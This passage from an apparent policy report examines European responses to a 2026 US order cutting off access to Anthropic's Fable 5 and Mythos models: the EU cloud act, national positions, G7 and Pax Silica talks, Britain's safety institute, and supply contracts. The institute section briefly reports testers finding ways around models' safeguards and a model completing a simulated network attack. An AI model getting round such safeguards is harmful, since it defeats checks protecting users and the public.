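| 3 | The same | More critical work | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
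| 4 | The same | The most critical work, such as defence | The act provides no exception |

The table's last column draws partly on Warso and Irion's (2026) analysis, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. They estimate that about 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1 and expect the act to preserve the status quo more than change it. CISPE, a trade association for cloud providers in Europe, also worries about loopholes for the large American companies, according to TechRadar's *'A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty'*.

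The Commission's own text supports part of this criticism. The Commission notes that cloud companies have launched "sovereign" versions of their services for worried Europeans, but finds that these do not remove the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption. Yet Warso and Irion conclude that level 2 would still allow such arrangements with American companies.

Level 3 is stricter. The Commission could approve a foreign country only if it met six conditions. Two of them are that the country has no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service and none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June directive did both, so the Commission could hardly approve the United States without ignoring its own conditions. Warso and Irion still see a danger because the Commission would decide after the act had passed, possibly under geopolitical pressure. They want it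 to consult the public first and publish its assessment of each condition.

The Leipzig company from the earlier example runs its repair-scheduling program on an American cloud. If the city's housing department wanted to subscribe, the company would need level 1, because software that customers use online counts as a cloud service. As a small company, it could write its own statement of conformity, which every EU country would have to accept automatically.

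Then the state police ask for the same program to look after their stations. If the German risk assessment put that work at level 3, the company would have to pay for an independent audit. The German authority would then have 60 days to examine the evidence, and the authorities of the other member states another 60 days to object. The company would probably also have to leave the American cloud, and it might decide that one police contract isn't worth the trouble.

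### Would a certificate have saved Fable 5?

The act's definition of a cloud service includes online access to an AI system, but not the system itself or its underlying model. An auditor would therefore check only the service that delivers the model.

Under this scheme, a police force that needed level 3 could not have bought Fable 5 from Anthropic, so it would have lost nothing on 12 June and would already have had to plan its work around something else. A town council at level 1 could have bought the model, provided Anthropic had met the basic criteria, and would have lost access that day along with everyone else.

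It is less clear whether a European cloud company could offer an American model to the police. Virkkunen listed control of the software supply chain among the criteria, so an auditor might object to the model. But the definition excludes models, which suggests that the model would be allowed. This is a serious gap in a law meant to protect against foreign interruption, because Washington restricted a closed model in June.

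The act would be more useful against an order that closed European accounts with American cloud providers. Public services at levels 3 and 4 would have a good chance of continuing to run. Most public services are at level 1 and would depend on their own backups. The act only requires governments to consider using several cloud providers at once, while Warso and Irion would make this the default.

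### Fifteen points out of 120

The act would also give European suppliers an advantage in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Public buyers would have to award some points for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry, for example by using European software or hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

Suppose an American company and a European one bid to supply a Spanish ministry with an AI system for sorting letters. The American bid gets 90 of the 105 points for price and quality, and the European bid gets 80. The ministry then awards 3 points to the American bid and 14 to the European one for their contribution to Europe. The European company wins by 94 to 93, but it would have lost if its product had been a little worse.

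The act states that these points must not be "decisive in the award of the contract". Read literally, that would make them useless, because they could never change a result. The Commission presumably means that they should settle close contests but not allow bad bids to win. A losing bidder may still use the literal reading to challenge an award.

This preference is the part of the act that applies most directly to AI models, since a ministry could reward a bidder for building its system on a European model. It would have made little difference on 12 June. A few more public bodies might have chosen Mistral by then, but the preference would not have applied to companies, which bought most of the American AI in use.

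Buyers could set aside the cloud rules if no recognised service could do the job, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. These exceptions address the objection that the act would force hospitals and schools to pay high prices for inferior services. They also weaken the act, because an administration used to Microsoft's software can often show that replacing it would be expensive. The Commission expects public bodies to save money on their computer systems in the long run. They may do so where a monopoly has kept prices up, but they would have to pay for the move first.

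Virkkunen cited the Commission's successful €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services as evidence that European suppliers can do the work. The tender is a useful trial, but even if the Commission spent the whole sum in one year, it would equal about 0.3 per cent of Synergy Research Group's 2024 figure for the European cloud market. The act would also let the Commission buy on behalf of national authorities, so that a small town could join a large contract. Governments would have to aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

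Private companies would have few new duties. Banks, power companies and others in critical sectors could choose to assess their own dependence in the same way as governments. The Commission could later require both these assessments and measures to reduce the risks, unless the Parliament or the Council objected within two months. The Commission also expects regulated companies to copy the public sector's requirements. A bank might do so if its supervisor encouraged it, but a games studio, which was more likely to be using Fable 5 in June, probably would not.

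### Data centres for whom?

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Governments would have to designate "acceleration zones" where operators could get planning and environmental permits more easily. Authorities would prepare one general permit for each zone, and a company building there would need extra permits only for anything it did not cover. The whole procedure would have to be finished within 12 months of a complete application.

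These rules do not reserve the zones for European companies, and the act requires governments to allocate resources in them on non-discriminatory terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could therefore build there too, and they have more money to do so than their European competitors. The EU could reach its capacity target while becoming more dependent on American clouds. The Commission plans to track the share of capacity that European companies own but has set no target for that share.

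Cattan (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, arguing that by putting AI and data centres first, the Commission is adopting the large technology companies' view of the future. He writes that a report in the Parliament pushes back. The Commission could reply that European models and clouds also need data centres, and that companies now send important work to foreign infrastructure because there isn't enough capacity at home. Both sides have a point, and which one turns out to be right will depend largely on who owns the new data centres.

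Electricity may be a tighter limit than permits. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, said that EU data centres used enough electricity in 2024 to supply nearly 20 million households, and that he expected demand to more than double by 2030. Jonas Geiping, the Tübingen researcher, pointed out in June that German power generation had fallen back to its 1985 level. The act's general permit does not cover the grid connection, so a company that gets its permit within 12 months may still have to wait years to be connected.

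More data centres would not have kept Fable 5 available on 12 June, but they would have made it easier to run an open-weight model afterwards.

### A European frontier model

The EU also finances computing for companies and researchers who want to train models. AI factories are public supercomputers with support staff, and gigafactories are planned sites for much larger projects. When the Commission first announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it wanted each to have about 100,000 advanced chips, 26 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, about what Anthropic pays xAI in ten weeks.

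The proposed act adds a category called "frontier AI priority projects". To qualify, a project would need at least three member states to pool computing time for it. The EU would then at least match their contribution from its share of the public supercomputers. If France, Germany and Spain together provided the use of 5,000 chips, for example, the project could have 10,000.

That would be a useful amount for a European laboratory, but the EU would contribute only the capacity it had available. The act guarantees computing time but not money for engineers or data. Three governments must also agree, which will take time, whereas Mistral released its model in October without such a committee.

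The act defines frontier AI as models that "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art. "Approach" could be read broadly. An official who wanted to call Large 4 a frontier model could probably find a benchmark to support the claim, even though its general score is less than half of Fable 5.2's. If the EU wants a substitute for the best American models, it would do better to name the tests its project has to pass.

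Some of the planned models are more modest. Jørgensen wants European companies to build one for the energy sector, trained on European data, that could help forecast demand or find faults in the grid. Such a model doesn't have to match Fable 5 at programming to be useful. It may be a better use of public money than a general model that is a year behind when it is released.

Of all the measures, a capable European model with published weights would have helped most on 12 June, because a company with a copy could have switched to it that night. But the EU had no such model then, and the package would at best produce one over several years.

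The Open Source Strategy could help sooner, because companies can already download good open-weight models. China Daily (2026) reports that the strategy will promote open-source alternatives in areas including cloud services and AI, and support their use by public administrations. Staff who could install an open-weight model would have been useful to those administrations in June. The strategy's €2 billion is less than 0.5% of the package's headline total. The cloud act would require public bodies to encourage the use of open-source software, while Warso and Irion want them to choose it first.

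### Chips that remain under American law

Virkkunen credits the first Chips Act (2023) with €52 billion of investment in Europe. She wants the second, the Chips Act 2.0, to win Europe a share of the market for AI-related components, which she expects to make up more than 70 per cent of all chip sales by 2030. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), the new act would expand Europe's capacity, especially in advanced chips. It would speed up permits for factories, support companies that design chips, stimulate demand for their products and monitor weak points in the supply chain.

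For a chip designer in Grenoble, this could mean more public support and more customers. The EU's cloud act would also give data-centre companies a reason to buy its chips. Under the act, a data centre that meets two of five criteria can become a "strategic project", with better access to public support. One criterion is using chips designed or made in the EU, but a data centre could meet two of the others and use only Nvidia processors.

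A European chip would not necessarily escape American export law, since the foreign direct product rule normally covers AI chips manufactured in Taiwan for European companies. The rule could also cover chips made in a Dresden factory that uses American machines. To avoid it, Europe would have to replace the design software and much of the factory equipment as well as the chip. This illustrates the objection by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, reported by China Daily, that the semiconductor supply chain is global.

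The cloud act does not deal with the problem either. Warso and Irion criticise it for leaving hardware out of the sovereignty assessment. A French cloud could therefore reach level 4 while running entirely on American processors. There are practical reasons to allow this, because a rule against American chips would leave almost no providers at the highest level, and an export ban would not stop installed chips from working. The Chips Act 2.0 would have had no effect on 12 June, because the directive restricted models, not chips.

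### Security or protectionism?

Foreign companies have mainly criticised the package as discriminatory. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) found that several groups in the EU supported the act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, feared losing access to the European cloud market. Virkkunen responded on 3 June that technological sovereignty "does not mean protectionism" and that Europe wanted to avoid depending on single dominant suppliers, "especially from non-like-minded countries". That description is awkward because the plan mostly affects American companies.

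The Commission has a better legal argument. The World Trade Organization's government procurement agreement generally requires its members to open public tenders to one another's companies, but allows an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. The act relies on this exception, so it lets governments exclude foreign-controlled providers only from work that affects public order.

The same limit causes the weakness that Warso and Irion criticise. They want the act to drop the public-order test, or at least define it broadly, so that more than about 30 per cent of public activities could qualify for the higher levels. If the EU did that, it would protect more services but find the act harder to defend in a trade dispute. A government can plausibly argue that foreign control of police databases endangers public order, but it would have more trouble making that case for a municipal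 swimming pool's booking system.

The June directive strengthened the Commission's case for the higher levels. Before it, an American company could argue that nobody had ever cut off an allied country's commercial AI service in this way. The 15 points for contributing to Europe's industry are harder to justify on security grounds. A bidder can earn some of them by using European research results, which have little to do with whether a foreign government can interrupt the service. This part of the act mildly favors domestic industry.

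Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) warned that favouring European firms in the most sensitive public contracts could further irritate the United States. The Parliament's researchers also note that American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules has increased. If the EU passed the act, it would need years to build up its own suppliers, while the American government could respond within days. This is a reason for the EU to prepare backups before it excludes any supplier.

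### The timetable

The Commission presented the package after multiple delays (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*). According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the cloud act now needs approval from both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and the two have an equal say.

The Council asked for common criteria for sovereign clouds in December 2025, so it accepts at least the general idea. Members of the Parliament argued in November that the act should give Europe more control over essential technology and help European industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the act as legislation in progress.

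If the two institutions agree quickly and the act enters into force on 1 July 2027, most of it would apply only from 1 July 2028, when governments would also have to finish their risk assessments. A public body that had to change its cloud provider could then take up to 12 months to do so. A police force might therefore complete its move in the summer of 2029, three years after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The Commission aims to have the most critical public services running on sovereign clouds by 2035.

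The Commission plans to do its part of this work with 25 full-time staff, 15 of whom already work there. They would have to review risk assessments from 27 countries, help settle disputes about certificates and organise joint purchases. Europe's cloud companies will need many more staff to move the customers.

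## Where do national governments in Europe differ?

Under the EU's proposed cloud act, each national government would assess how sensitive its own public services are, and so decide how strictly the act applied at home, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. A hospital booking system might therefore need a European-controlled cloud in France but stay on an American one in Sweden. On 9 June, three days before the directive, telecommunications ministers called the Commission's plans a move in the right direction, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is moving in the right*. They disagreed, however, on how far to go, and similar differences held up a decision for a long time in an older dispute.

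### The certificate that stalled

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has spent years drafting a common certificate for secure cloud services. France wanted it to include a "sovereignty requirement" that would keep out providers subject to foreign law, like the one in its national certificate, SecNumCloud. Italy, Spain and Germany supported France. *Technical is political* (2025), a brief from the EU's foreign policy institute, EUISS, reports that seven other governments signed a paper against the requirement in July 2022, arguing that it would exclude too many companies.

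ENISA's draft of May 2023 included the requirement, which would have kept data in Europe and guaranteed that European law took precedence. EUISS reports that twelve governments led by the Netherlands then objected. A draft of March 2024 left the requirement out, but the argument continued, and in November 2025 EUISS still described a certificate that "divides Europe". Meanwhile, a French cloud company with SecNumCloud certification had no equivalent certificate that every other EU country would recognise.

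Germany had changed sides. Lawfare lists it with the Netherlands and Denmark among the free-trading countries that blocked France's earlier plans to build up European cloud companies. This disagreement may be why the cloud act has four levels, which let France be strict without forcing Sweden to follow. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, asked that all countries apply "the same standards". Otherwise, a small software company could qualify for a contract in one country but need a different cloud provider for the same work in another.

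The cloud act also came before the Commission late. AI Frontiers attributes its repeated delays to the complexity of moving at American speed, and there is no public evidence that any one national government caused them.

### European preference or open competition?

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, told her colleagues on 9 June that France wanted "to go further" than the Commission and guarantee a European preference in public contracts. She also asked for a common fund to create "European champions". Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, said that "market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed", and that he didn't want the act to add bureaucracy. Yet he called the two governments "perfectly aligned", and they planned to present a joint definition of a sovereign cloud at a Paris trade fair the following week.

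Germany's own purchases suggest that it differs less from France than the two countries' slogans imply. Wildberger said Germany had awarded two of its largest cloud contracts to European consortia involving SAP, Telekom and Schwarz Digits because they were the most competitive "on all criteria". He did not list the criteria. If they included freedom from foreign control, Germany was already favouring European bidders indirectly. Otherwise, those bidders won without needing the French preference.

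Germany has gone further in defence. Its armed forces will not use Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for their military cloud and AI project, and have been examining European alternatives, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026). That decision dates from April, so the June directive can't have prompted it. In practice, Germany keeps an American supplier out of its most sensitive work and defends competition for the rest, roughly as the Cloud and AI Development Act proposes.

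Commercial interests may explain some of the remaining difference. Large German manufacturers such as Siemens use models from several countries, so they benefit from a wide choice. France has Mistral and several cloud companies that would gain customers from a preference. However, neither minister gave this as a reason, and Germany also has cloud companies that would benefit.

Sweden's Erik Slottner instead wanted customers to be able to move their data easily, "so that they are not locked into a single system" if it turned out to be unsafe. Public bodies could then keep American suppliers and leave them when necessary. This works well when a supplier gradually becomes less trustworthy. It would have helped less with an order like the one in June, which Anthropic carried out within five hours, unless the customer already had a copy running elsewhere.

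### Who would confront Washington?

French politicians competed to condemn the directive. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of President Macron's party, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally also called for AI sovereignty. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister and presidential candidate, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight", as Bracy reports. With an election due in 2027, the politicians risked nothing by making such remarks. France took a firmer position when it objected to the EU joining Pax Silica.

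Military dependence on the United States may help explain why Poland and Estonia signed the 2022 paper against the sovereignty requirement. Both border Russia and rely heavily on American forces, whereas France has its own nuclear weapons, so they probably want to avoid a quarrel with the United States over cloud contracts. But military dependence alone is a poor explanation, given who else signed the paper.

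| Countries | Sovereignty requirement for clouds, 2022 | In NATO in July 2022 | On the American favoured list for chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Spain | For | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, Netherlands | Against | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland, Sweden | Against | No | Yes |
| Estonia, Greece, Poland | Against | Yes | No |

Ireland and Sweden were outside NATO but took the same side as Poland. The seven countries probably shared a commercial interest, since none had a cloud industry large enough to gain much from excluding American providers, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several of those providers.

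The AI Diffusion Rule's favoured list included all four countries that had wanted to shut American providers out of sensitive work, but not Poland, Estonia or Greece, even though Poland and Estonia had supported an open cloud market. A Polish official could conclude either that Poland needs suppliers Washington doesn't control or that it needs a closer relationship with Washington to make the next list. Standerski's request for uniform European standards is compatible with both conclusions, and such standards would at least keep Brussels from adding a second division to the single market.

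AI Frontiers compares access to American AI with the American nuclear umbrella, since both may have drawbacks for the countries that depend on them. If Washington restricted a model, a country on NATO's eastern border, such as Poland, would have to weigh any protest against its need for American troops, while France would not. No European government appears to have retaliated for the June directive.

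### Should Europe build its own models?

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published its note on the directive on 15 June. It saw the shutdown as part of a pattern that included Adobe's suspension of services in Venezuela in 2019 and the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been unable to use American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council expected AI to change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few companies and governments control.

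The council mainly criticized European policy for concentrating on supply. A company can build a good model or cloud and still fail because nobody buys it. The council therefore wanted a European preference in public procurement, more orders from large industrial companies, and rules or tax incentives to make switching easier. Le Hénanff's proposal covers only public procurement. Orders from industry matter more for AI, since companies buy most of it, but no minister can require Renault or Siemens to choose a European model.

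The council also asked who would use the data centres now being built in France. If an American laboratory rents 90 of every 100 new chips, French developers gain access to 10. AI Frontiers would welcome such a tenant for the leverage it brings. The council thought this arrangement would not solve the problem of data sovereignty or keep the profits in Europe. A government that wants both the leverage and computing capacity for its own developers has to decide how much of each data centre to reserve for them, because both uses need the same chips and electricity.

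The council thought it risky to concentrate on applications and leave the underlying models to others. It wanted France and Europe to set aside part of their public supercomputers, such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany, for frontier research. It also warned that France was falling further behind in keeping and attracting AI specialists, a problem that more computing time alone would not fix.

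The economic case for this is weaker than the security case. In a footnote, the council conceded that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet. If so, a French manufacturer loses little by using a six-month-old model, and the state would be paying for capability that few companies need. Mythos was the council's better example, because once Europe had lost access to the newest security model, it could not simply buy a replacement.

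British ministers have so far declined to make a national model their main aim. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has allocated £500 million to invest in British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the minister that the institute could lead a team to train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

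Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 processors, which would cost about $114 million at $30,000 each. A government could rent that many for a few months for much less, so Tarassenko's figure is not absurd. But the resulting model might resemble Large 4. It could be useful for work on confidential public-sector data without replacing the model that British users lost in June.

France and Britain also disagree about open-weight models. The French council regards warnings of catastrophic risk partly as a way for large companies to keep the technology to themselves, and it defended open models because outsiders can examine them. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British law and noted that nobody can easily control an open model after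 publication. That difficulty also makes an open model a good backup for a company worried about American export controls. A strict British law might reduce the number of such backups, depending on which releases it covered.

### Leverage and the Dutch

The Netherlands already has in ASML what the British government is trying to build, yet Dutch users lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. ASML's position has given the Dutch government a say over controls on Dutch exports, but no right to American models.

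ASML also gives Washington a way to pressure the Dutch. If the Dutch government threatened to withhold machines from American customers, it could prompt Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would further limit ASML's sales to China. This helps explain why the Dutch have defended open trade in technology, although they led the opposition to the cloud requirement mainly as buyers.

Dutch opinion has moved since then. In March 2025 the Dutch parliament passed motions asking the government to rely less on American software companies and to set up a cloud under Dutch control. After the June directive, Geert Wilders, a far-right party leader, joined the calls for AI sovereignty. However, the motions do not commit any ministry to cancel a contract, and a Dutch state cloud would not include a frontier model.

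### What early access gave Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, usually before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. ENISA did not begin testing a version of Mythos until September.

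The British government used those five months to warn people. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators, and the minister told the Lords that many basic precautions also made the new models less effective as weapons. This was an advantage over the EU, though EU companies can follow the published advice just as easily as British ones.

Testing access did not let British companies use the model. In April the government was still negotiating a restricted version for them, especially for financial firms, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). Testing access also did not exempt them from the June directive. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for an exemption,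 and that a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one.

The New Statesman (2026) reported in June that some British opponents of Brexit had privately come to think leaving the EU was useful, because Britain could make its own deals with Washington on computing power and models. It also observed that the directive made "no exception for best friends". The obvious way to make a deal was through the two governments' technology agreement, but the United States had halted it the previous December, according to Bloomberg's *Starmer’s Trump-Whispering Tested by Rifts Over BBC and Tech* (2025).

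The institute could not delay a release either. During the Lords debate, a member said AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not address the rest of the claim.

In September the institute's own access became uncertain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organisations had it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official defended this as "our policy with every new frontier model", according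 to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had launched the models in question two days earlier, and pre-release testing is of little use if AISI has to wait until the public has the model too.

The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days without access. That fits the dates of the two newspaper reports, but the interruption was longer if the same policy had kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Britain evidently has enough influence to get a request withdrawn within weeks. Germany and Poland have no comparable institute that could lose access.

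Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access. Evaluators in the United States and other national institutes already use Inspect, its free testing software. This may be a sounder source of leverage than privileged access, but it is modest, since anyone who has the software can keep using it after a dispute with Britain.

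The Commons committee would rather give the state a legal right to see models before release. It acknowledged that most developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could still forbid companies to offer untested models in Britain, which would give developers that want British customers a strong reason to cooperate. But if Washington had told a developer to wait, the law would keep its model from British companies until the American review ended.

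## Can Europe secure guaranteed access to American models?

European leaders sought guaranteed access to American frontier models twice in June 2026, first at the G7 summit in Evian and then when the EU joined the Pax Silica alliance. Washington did not promise it either time, and no agreement announced by early December includes such a guarantee. Europe has things that American companies and officials want, but most of its ways of applying pressure are slow or expensive, and its legal instruments were designed for other disputes.

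### The scheme discussed at Evian

The G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still unavailable to everyone. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates approached Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner and discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Lutnick had signed the directive the previous Friday. The G7 proposal was separate from the US trusted partner programme.

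One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A scheme for G7 countries would have covered France, Germany and Italy but left out the other 24 EU members, unless Washington had accepted the EU itself as a partner. A scheme for companies could have included a Polish bank, but American officials would have had to vet the bank, and a small software firm would have had little chance of being included. Under either scheme, Lutnick could presumably have withdrawn the partners' exemption.

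President Emmanuel Macron, the host, led the talks on 17 June and discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The G7 Research Group (2026) notes that the heads of several AI companies had never before joined a working session with G7 leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told them that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, The National (2026) reported. She also praised American efforts to make developers release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Her remarks were in effect a polite request for Washington to restore the access it had just withdrawn.

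The G7's final text, *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks and opportunities, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph doesn't mention access to models. The leaders also call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

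In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) said that the response to dangerous models "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced a platform where democracies would agree common standards and share information about security, and said ministers would finalise it in September. His prepared remarks did not mention trusted partners.

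Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, so nobody needed an exemption any more, and the follow-up turned to safety. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a chair's statement about sharing information on risks and incidents. The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the four G7 bodies that already deal with the subject, but did not decide to create it. The report mentions no access scheme. No government seems to have rejected the trusted partners proposal publicly, but it had disappeared from the G7's work within four months.

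### What the EU got for joining Pax Silica

The Commission proposed joining Pax Silica in early June, while it was preparing its own Tech Sovereignty Package. At the time, it was treating the Trump administration carefully to avoid endangering a new trade deal, according to an article published by WITA, an American trade association. France objected. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a report that the French had called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe". France gave way once it had an informal assurance about chip controls, and the EU joined in the last week of June. The Pax Silica declaration is political and has no legal force.

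Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign it. His main request was guaranteed future access to advanced American chips and models. Reiners, relying on an account in *Foreign Policy*, writes that Viola "returned to Brussels empty-handed".

The EU had leverage because Washington wants European help to break China's hold on critical minerals. But Viola had come to sign, so the Americans had little reason to offer anything in return. France did better by withholding its agreement until it received an assurance, although that was informal too.

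Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, sets out the American case in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. The essay is aimed at United Nations plans and never mentions Europe, Viola's request or the June directive, though Reiners reads it as a dismissal of Europe's ambitions. Helberg imagines forty governments each paying for a national AI champion. They would get forty companies, all too small, copying last year's product while American firms developed the next one, which he calls "synchronized mediocrity". He thinks trusted countries should each contribute what they do best, as the United States did with 5G mobile networks. No American company made the core equipment, so American firms bought it from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

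Helberg is right that duplication is expensive, and 27 separate European models would be a good example. His 5G comparison is less helpful to a company deciding whether to rely on an American model. An operator that owns a Swedish base station could keep using it for some time if Sweden stopped exporting them, but a company that uses a model through an API would have nothing to keep using if its access ended. The US government could answer this objection by guaranteeing access, as Reiners recommends, but Helberg doesn't offer such a guarantee.

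Pax Silica has not given Europe guaranteed access since then. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to an American attempt to develop the alliance further. A few days later, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks exposed to China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report. The summary does not name the partners or mention access to models.

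### Canada, Paris and Qatar

Reiners writes that by October the EU and Canada were planning to join forces to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada is a natural partner because its users also lost Fable 5 in June. But Canada cannot give the EU access to American models, so the partnership's value would have to come from joint purchases or joint development. AI Frontiers suggests the Eurofighter as an example, a combat aircraft that several European governments ordered together. A developer would lose more if Washington cut off one large joint customer than if it cut off a single ministry.

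On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral among the companies. The United States, Germany and the EU did not sign. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but their commitments are about testing models, accountability and reporting incidents. Developers also promise to maintain mechanisms for shutting down their models. These are a sensible precaution against a model getting out of control, but a developer could also use them to carry out a government order. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

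Qatar got a more definite promise two weeks later, though only about chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, as many as the Commission planned for one European gigafactory. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar accepted strict rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The deal follows an economic partnership that the department values at at least $1.2 trillion, including Qatari investment in the United States.

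The EU had only a vague American promise on chips from August 2025, without the figure and date that Viola would have welcomed. But most EU companies can already buy chips for use at home without a licence, so an agreement like Qatar's would give them little. A promise about chips is also easier to keep than one about models, because chips go on working after delivery. A guarantee of access to models would restrict the American government for as long as anyone in Europe used them.

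### Can a contract bind a supplier under government orders?

Paul Röttger, an Oxford researcher, proposed that Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This would be quicker than developing the European models that Konrad Rieck and Gitta Kutyniok called for, but it depends on how well contracts would protect access after an order like the one Lutnick sent.

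Even if the Danish claims-software company had had a contract with Anthropic guaranteeing a year's access to Fable 5, Anthropic would still have switched the model off, because Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties. American contract law generally excuses a supplier who can't perform because of a government order, unless the contract says otherwise, and many commercial contracts contain a *force majeure* clause that does the same. A Danish judge could order Anthropic to resume the service, but its managers would be very unlikely to risk prison in the United States by complying.

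The Danish company could have negotiated compensation payable even after a government order. At €10,000 for each of the 12 working days between 15 and 30 June, Anthropic would have owed it €120,000. If 1 per cent of Anthropic's 300,000 business customers had the same clause, the total would be €360 million. Anthropic would either refuse such terms or charge a lot for them. If it accepted, it would have a strong reason to argue with Washington, and the Danish company would have money for a substitute but still no access to Fable 5.

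More useful clauses would cover what a supplier can still legally do under an order. Anthropic's older models kept working in June, so it could have honoured a promise to keep one of them available for two years. It could also promise to pass on any warning it received, help customers switch and refund payments for unused services.

Asking Anthropic to deposit a copy of the weights with a trustee in Europe would not guarantee a customer access. The June directive also required a licence for transfers within a country, so the trustee would have needed American permission to hand over the copy after 12 June. The customer would need to have the weights already, and few developers would agree to that, since the weights are their most valuable property and every extra copy makes them easier to steal.

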